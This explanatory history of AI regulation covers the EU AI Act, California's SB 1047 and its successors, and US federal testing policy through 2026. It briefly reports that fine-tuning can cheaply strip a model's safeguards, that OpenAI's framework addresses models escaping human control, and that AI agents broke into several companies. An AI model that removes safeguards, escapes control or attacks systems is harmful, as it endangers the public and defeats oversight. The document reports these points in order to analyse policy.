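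In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones arriving. Because nobody knows beforehand which apps will succeed, fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones, and the researchers estimated that users eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. Thierer made a similar point about businesses that never come into being. But the estimate leaves out the value of privacy, and some of the vanished apps may have depended on collecting data they should not have had. Because the store is global, the study also lacked a good comparison group of apps unaffected by the law.

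These results apply only partly to AI. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including a student with one app, whereas the upper tier of the AI Act covers perhaps a dozen developers, for whom training a single model has typically cost tens of millions of dollars. A compliance team costing €2 million a year would take 2% of revenue at a company earning €100 million, but 0.02% at one earning €10 billion. The GDPR studies are therefore a better guide to the effects of the Act's high-risk rules, which will apply to many small firms, than to those of its upper-tier rules.

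### Evidence on the AI Act itself

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect. The EU concedes in the Omnibus that the burden of complying has been "heavier than expected", but it attributes this to standards and authorities not being ready on time and gives no figure.

Cédric O warned in October 2023 that the Act could "kill" Mistral, which was at the centre of that year's dispute along with Aleph Alpha. In September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with ASML as the lead investor. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024, a year before those duties applied, and its founder said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. Mistral might have raised more without the Act, so the law may still have hurt it, but the prediction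 of ruin looks wrong.

Some products have also reached Europeans late or not at all. In 2024 Meta chose not to release models in the EU that handle both images and text, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about data protection, so it is better evidence about the GDPR than about the AI Act.

Europe was behind in AI well before the Act could have had much effect. ChatGPT came out more than two years before the first bans applied. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and three from Europe. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, listed several causes in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). European venture funds raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American ones, and European industry paid two to three times as much for electricity as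 American industry. Draghi also blamed regulation, including the GDPR and the AI Act, so his report supports neither side completely. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, four years before the GDPR applied, which fits a shortage of capital better than it fits regulation.

The race argument is weaker against this law than against many national rules. American and Chinese companies must obey the Act when they sell in Europe, so a European developer does not give them an advantage there by complying. Foreign companies can still train and sell a model elsewhere without meeting the Act's requirements, but a small European firm that sells mostly at home cannot avoid them.

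Stuart Russell called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies do (Mukherjee (2023), in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*). The comparison shows how lightly governments regulated AI in 2023, but it is little evidence of what regulation costs. The AI4People Institute argued more convincingly that companies invest more readily when they know which products will be legal, and that one European law is cheaper to follow than many different codes. This seems plausible for a finished law, but for its first two years the Act gave developers of high-risk systems deadlines without the standards they needed to plan for them. Bengio and colleagues expected compliance to become a selling point, but this is untested because few customers have yet been able to compare a certified system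 with an uncertified one.

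## California's vetoed safety bill and the state laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, while the EU was completing its broader AI Act, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill addressing the danger that a very large model might cause a disaster or help someone else cause one. The bill mattered far beyond California because most of the leading American developers are based there. The field's best-known researchers disagreed about it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled photographs helped start the deep learning boom.

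### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. President Biden's 2023 order used the same number of operations. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had taken about a tenth as many operations to train, so the bill would have applied only to future models.

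The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harms", which the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines narrowly. These include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that acts with little supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also count. The definition excludes harms to which the model contributed only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

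Suppose a company planned to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million. Under the bill it would have had these duties:

1. Before training, it protects the model against theft, makes sure it can shut the model down, and writes a safety plan. The plan describes the tests it will run and the conditions for a shutdown. The company publishes the plan, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.
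2. Before using the model for anything except training and testing, it assesses whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and adds safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remains, it may not use or release the model.
3. Within 30 days of first use or release, and every year after that, a senior officer sends the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance.
4. From 2026, an independent auditor checks every year whether the company has met its duties.
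5. If someone steals the model, or a safety control fails in a way that makes a critical harm more likely, the company tells the attorney general within 72 hours.

The second step also covered models that a company used only internally, which the EU's law largely leaves out. But the company did the assessment itself, and no official had to approve a release.

If something went wrong, a court would have asked whether the company had taken "reasonable care", considering the quality of its plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million in this example. These fines would have applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat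 to public safety. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

The bill would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported a dangerous model to the state, a protection that some AI company staff had publicly requested that June. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the compute threshold and the rules for auditors. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

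### The dispute over liability

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They thought catastrophic harm might be possible within years, and they did not trust voluntary promises from companies with so much money at stake. They also argued against the prediction that start-ups would leave the state. Few start-ups can spend $100 million on a model, they said, and the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

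Li (2024) objected in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the original developer could be liable when someone else misused a model. She argued that no developer can foresee every use, so developers would become defensive and release less. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought the law should regulate the blender and the bomb but not the motor. LeCun made a similar distinction between products and research in 2023.

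In *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li, Marcus pointed out that the bill required developers to consider a short list of extreme harms and take reasonable precautions against them, not to predict every use. Bengio and colleagues added that it did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for a disaster no matter how careful it was.

The comparison with a motor is also flawed because a model, unlike a motor, may contain knowledge that its user lacks, such as instructions for building a bomb, and the developer can test for that knowledge before anyone else gets access. Li and Ng had a stronger point about uncertainty. No court had decided what reasonable care means for a model more capable than any before it, so even the developer of a harmless model would have had to guess. Companies must also pay for tests and audits even if their models turn out to be safe, which Bengio and colleagues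 overlooked when they argued that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if those risks were science fiction.

### Open weights and universities

Li also feared that the shutdown requirement would put a "kill switch" in every large model. Programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could turn off at any time, and universities would suffer most, because their students learn from open-weight models that companies release.

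Lawmakers had already dealt with most of this objection. After amendments in June, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, not those other people had downloaded. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a reply to Li that Wiener's office helped arrange, Bengio (2024) noted that this exception was meant to allow open release.

But a developer also had to take reasonable care that altered copies of its model would not cause a critical harm, which is difficult once the weights are public. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can cheaply remove its safeguards. The Assembly committee compared the amounts of data needed to train and to fine-tune OpenAI's models. GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable specification.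 Fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others had altered so easily. Under the final bill, someone who altered a model became responsible as its developer only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

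Stanford law professor Mark Lemley concluded in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the amendments had reduced the burden on open release but left it significant. A company whose model could help make a biological weapon might have had to keep the weights private to comply. Bengio accepted this consequence. He cited an open image model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this use, but nobody could take the model back.

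Li and Bengio therefore agreed more than it seemed about what the bill would do to the most dangerous open models. They disagreed about how often a developer would have to hold a model back, and whether the public or the developer should make that decision. Li admitted that no university model came near the threshold, but she thought some might reach it if public funding grew. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, shared the bill's aim of accountability. However, Jernite told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models and might struggle with rules written for big companies.

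### Which objections the amendments met

The California Chamber of Commerce had found a contradiction in an early draft. A developer could get an exemption by showing that its model had no hazardous capabilities, but it had to show this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption. In August lawmakers replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the weaker duty to take reasonable care. They dropped a proposed state agency and the penalty of perjury for false statements of compliance. They also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which protected small firms that adapt other companies' models.

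The amendments did not satisfy opponents who rejected the bill's basic approach. In the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies acknowledged the changes but complained that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". Ng said he would welcome a law against fake pornography made without people's consent. Wiener replied that other California bills covered such harms and that one bill could not do everything.

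### Companies, employees and the vote

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that regulation was a job for the federal government, and Google and Meta also raised objections, as ThePrint reported. In 2023 Sam Altman had asked the Senate to require government licences, a stricter measure than anything in SB 1047. A preference for national law is consistent with that request, but Congress was not close to passing such a law. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety is affiliated with a group that sponsored the bill, argued that a state law would keep duties like those in Biden's order in force even if a future president cancelled the order, as Donald Trump later did.

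In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought such regulation was premature. The company then offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed it, and they accepted many of its proposed changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Elon Musk also supported the bill. The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

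On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Hinton signed the statement, as did Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. The signers were a small share of these companies' staff, but they knew how the companies tested models, so their statement is useful evidence against the claim that the testing was impractical. It does not settle the dispute over liability.

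The bill had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May. At the end of August the Assembly approved the amended version by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that there was a problem to fix and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill's threshold covered only expensive models. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

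To meet the first of these complaints, a law would have to cover more models. The second suggests regulating uses, but that leaves the same gap as in the EU debate when someone asks a general-purpose model for help with a weapon. Newsom was right that cost is a rough measure of danger, and it also changes over time. If the price of computing power fell by half, the $150 million training run in the example would cost $75 million and would no longer be covered, although the model would be just as capable. The bill let officials adjust the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum.

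### The expert working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help design better rules. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Critics of the veto could object that Newsom had given the task to Li, a leading opponent of the bill whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

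The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments collect reports of accidents. It drew partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had kept evidence of harm from the public. The group considered the amount of computation a useful first filter for deciding which models to regulate, but advised against relying on it alone. It also found that evidence of serious risks had grown since the veto. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

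Li's group and the supporters of SB 1047 now agreed on disclosure, outside checks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The group did not call for the bill's two most disputed parts, which were the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and the duty to prevent harm by altered copies.

### Three narrower laws

Wiener turned much of this advice into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a July draft that still required independent audits, but not until 2030, so that enough auditors could enter the business. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before the final vote.

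New York legislators passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act, which she signed in March 2026, largely follows California's law and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce detailed rules. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has since opened registration for large developers.

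Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state was the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also bars Illinois cities from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and lets companies comply by meeting equivalent federal standards.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
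|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing power | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Published safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required for critical incidents |
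| **Independent audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Start date** | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on model size, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller systems may become dangerous and recommends that future laws use criteria beyond computing power. Its revenue test exempts small companies from the main duties, however much their models cost to train.

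SB 53 also brought back CalCompute and whistleblower protections. Large developers must send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, a requirement that partly overlaps with the second step in SB 1047. None of the three states has revived the mandatory shutdown capability, the customer checks by data centres or the Board of Frontier Models.

The biggest change is in what a company can be punished for. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a company's precautions were too weak, even if it had followed its own plan. The newer laws mainly punish a developer for failing to publish a plan, follow it or report an accident. A company with an undemanding plan can comply, and in California it can weaken the plan later if it publishes the change and gives a reason. But California can fine a company for breaking its plan before anyone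 is hurt, whereas fines under SB 1047 would have required actual harm or an imminent threat. The fines are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties and far less for the leading ones.

### The first test of compliance

The leading companies have published safety frameworks, as SB 53 requires. Many had done so before it was compulsory, so publication alone is weak evidence that they have become more careful.

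The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the framework required extra safeguards against such a model escaping human control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not do, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 1047, said "it looks like OpenAI is saying that the criteria was ambiguous" when it should have admitted ignoring its plan or updated the plan first, according to Intelligibberish's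 *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported.

Outsiders could make this accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and the law required the company to follow it. But OpenAI had also written the disputed sentence, and an auditor of the kind Illinois will require would have to interpret the same wording. SB 1047 would have required safety plans to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to easily tell whether a developer had followed them.

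## The US federal government: from deregulation to voluntary testing, 2025 to 2026

The federal government was removing its own AI rules and trying to override the states' rules while California, New York and Illinois were writing safety laws for frontier developers. It partly changed course in spring 2026, after a new model proved alarmingly good at breaking into computers. Officials who had campaigned against regulation began asking to examine such models before release.

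### The case for putting innovation first

Vice-President JD Vance presented the administration's position to other governments at the Paris summit in February 2025. He compared AI to the steam engine, predicted more productive workers and better medical treatment, and warned that this new industrial revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle in favour of permissionless innovation.

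The administration's strategy of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), adds that AI has "nearly limitless potential in biology", including cures for new diseases. On this view, every month of delay harms people, though nobody can identify them. The investor Marc Andreessen made the point most harshly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, calling deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Sunstein had made a calmer version of the argument about patients who die while a regulator tests a drug.

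Vance also said that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists supported and bootleggers profited from. To counter concentrated power, the action plan promoted open competition by encouraging open-weight models, which start-ups can adapt without depending on a large company.

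The last argument concerns competition with China. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it and the West would not. David Sacks, an investor who became President Donald Trump's AI adviser, summarized the official strategy in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Sacks wrote that Trump had declared a global race and that "the way to win it was to be pro-innovation".

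The argument about incumbents fits Sam Altman's request for licences in 2023 but little that happened later. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, and Microsoft and Meta made it a top priority to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The argument about cures is stronger, but it applies more to some rules than to others. According to the action plan, slow adoption, especially in fields like health care, held back the benefits of AI more than any shortage of models. If so, rules that keep hospitals from using existing systems may cause many deaths, far more than a few weeks' wait for the newest model would.

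### The campaign against state laws

Three days after revoking President Biden's 2023 order, President Trump issued *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order placed no duties on developers. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". They also had to write an action plan within 180 days.

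States could still regulate AI, but in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped them from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The bill would have overridden state laws, which is called preemption, without putting national rules in their place. Sacks supported the moratorium. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save it by cutting it to five years and exempting some laws, but their deal collapsed during an all-night session.

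On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was certain to fail. But the vote showed that preemption without replacement rules could not pass. Another attempt, in the annual defence bill, failed that December.

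Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 11 December, relies on lawsuits and money:

- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some federal broadband funds, as far as the law allows.
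- Other agencies consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing those it has.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The order asked officials to look for laws that violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 was an obvious candidate because its main duty is disclosure. The best-known case so far, though, challenges a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI brought the suit and the Justice Department joined it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

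The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March. It would let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centres go and control their own use of AI. States could not regulate AI development, or penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. Congress would not create a new AI regulator and would rely on existing agencies and industry standards to oversee AI.

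If Congress adopted these recommendations, it would probably override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the framework proposes no equivalent national requirements. It recommends only that security agencies understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework is not binding, because it makes recommendations to Congress and gives no instructions to agencies.

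### The Mythos disclosure

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at hacking for general release. Finding a software flaw and writing a program that uses it to break in had been slow work for specialists, and Mythos could do much of it alone. Defenders need the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers do, so Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software.

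Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting about the AI model Mythos (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Bessent described the model as "very powerful" and said that some banks were better protected than others.

The alarm was at first based on the developer's own account, and a company gains publicity by calling its product dangerous. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. The officials were therefore reacting to a real advance, though perhaps a narrower one than the first reports implied.

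Officials disagreed about what to do. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning approval by a regulator before sale. Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, and Hassett later denied that anyone wanted a large new bureaucracy. Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should run tests. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published new testing agreements with developers, then had to take the page down within days.

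On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an order on AI testing a few hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Senate adviser, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea", but that slow reviews could greatly hinder innovation.

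### What the June order allows

Trump signed a version of the order 12 days later, on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), testing works like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and other agencies develop secret tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models".
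2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days in the order come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

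The designation depends on what a model can do, not on how much computation was used to train it. This addresses Gavin Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one. But only people with access to the secret tests can tell whether a model meets the NSA's threshold, whereas anyone can calculate whether training it took more than 10^26 operations. The tests also cover only hacking, not whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

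The order does not require developers to take part, and it bars officials from using its testing provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Biden's order had required developers to report their own test results. Trump's goes further by asking for access to the model itself, but developers can decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) saw the order as voluntary in form but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders said in a statement quoted by California Insider that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

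### Intervention without published rules

The order's bar on licensing covers only its section on testing, and the administration soon began deciding case by case who could use new models. On 12 June, ten days after the order, a Commerce Department directive under export-control law forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI released it in stages.

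Anthropic restored Mythos for a limited group after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had made "significant progress". Fable returned later, and a successor, Fable 5.2, was generally available by November. The episode doesn't fit Vance's warning about incumbents, since Anthropic had warned about hacking and urged stronger safeguards, then faced the most severe restriction.

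Sacks, who had by then left his post as adviser, warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, thought competition between laboratories had driven AI's rapid progress and that the new controls could interrupt it. Many executives and investors objected more to uncertainty about the rules than to regulation itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

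Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August. In a letter described by Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, they asked what standards made a model a security risk, which law allowed the export orders, which agencies decided and how a company could appeal. A written licensing law would have settled all four questions. By refusing to create one, the administration avoided a permanent bureaucracy but gave companies less certainty than they would have had under many of the rules they opposed.

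The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, and officials announced on 3 August that they had finished it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes. The framework came only weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

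Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, and some questions might help attackers. Neither reason explains hiding the procedure. Without seeing it, outsiders cannot judge whether the review is strict or whether a company can decline it without consequences. Developers have reason to doubt that they can, since Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon ended with the company labeled a supply chain risk.

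### How large is the American lead?

Trump postponed the order on the grounds that testing might make the United States lose its lead over China. Whether it would depends on how long the lead is and how much a test would shorten it.

Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the estimate also roughly measures how far freely available models lag behind the frontier. It covers only released models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese laboratories may too.

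The American lead seems to be shorter in hacking. In May Sacks expected Chinese models to have advanced hacking abilities "within the next six months or so". Within weeks, Axios reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models. If those comparisons included models as strong as Mythos, Chinese developers needed about three months to catch up. Trump could be right that the United States leads overall even if it has almost no lead in hacking, the ability that prompted the order.

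How much a review delays a developer's releases depends on whether the developer can keep working during it. Suppose a developer needs four months to build each model and every review takes one month. The table shows the month in which it can release each model.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Work on the next model continues during review** | 5 | 9 | 13 |
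| **Work on the next model waits for the review** | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If work on the next model continues during the month of testing, every model arrives one month late, and a seven-month lead shrinks to six months and stays there. If that work has to wait, the company loses another month with each model, and the lead is gone after seven models. The June order affects only release, so the first case applies. One month is an upper estimate of the lost lead, because the company can use the new model in its own research while the government tests it. The company still loses a month of sales and of learning from customers.

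Nobody outside the process knows how long the government's tests take. Companies' own tests have varied widely in length. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. Thirty days is a compromise between the time needed to run a fixed set of hacking problems, which may take days, and the time needed to find a danger that nobody thought to test for, which can take much longer.

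The United States could also lose customers while keeping its technical lead. The senators feared that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could switch off American ones without notice. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University agreed that this unpredictability hurt American companies, but thought price mattered more. Businesses can download and adapt a Chinese model instead of paying for a closed one they do not need. DoorDash, for example, planned to keep its sensitive work with an American provider and use cheaper Chinese models for routine analysis. Releasing the most expensive American models faster would do little to win back that routine work. Bresnick added that Beijing might also cut off foreign users, since Chinese officials were reportedly discussing this for their most advanced models.

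The American lead can also be a reason to test. The 2025 action plan argued that dangers in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. A government that tests a model seven months before rivals match it has seven months to fix the software in banks, hospitals and power grids. If the lead in hacking is only three months, a 30-day test uses a third of that time, but defenders who never learn of the danger can't use any of it. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to short tests whose results reach the people who have to fix the software, though it remains a strong objection to long delays.

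### What changed officials' minds

The sequence of events suggests that a demonstrated capability did more than researchers' statements to change the administration's policy. The pause letter and the extinction statement had been public for almost two years when Trump returned to office, yet he cancelled the main federal measure that had followed them. The administration changed course within two months of the Mythos disclosure. A legal commentary published by Mondaq names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst. The content of the order also supports this reading, since it covers the danger Mythos had revealed but not the others in the 2023 texts. The petition by AI company employees came in July, after Trump had signed the order.

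But researchers had done some of the preparation. The action plan of July 2025 had already recommended that the government work with developers to test frontier models for security risks. It gave the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name for the safety institute set up in 2023. The officials who wanted testing in 2026 therefore had a written policy, an experienced agency and companies used to cooperating. The disclosure came from a company whose founders had long warned about AI. The company tested for dangerous abilities and held back a product because of the results. If another developer had released the same model without such tests, officials might first have learned of its abilities from an attack.

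Facial recognition followed a similar pattern. City councils acted after researchers had measured the errors of products already on sale. A claim about hacking is also easy to check, because a bank can confirm that its own software contains the flaw. Researchers who fear that people will lose control of a superhuman system cannot demonstrate this in advance. They can show warning signs in weaker models, but officials must then decide how far those signs apply to stronger ones.

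## AI company staff ask for the means to slow down, 2025 to 2026

While federal officials were still removing AI rules, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", a much stronger demand than the 2023 pause letter it had organised. The statement appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

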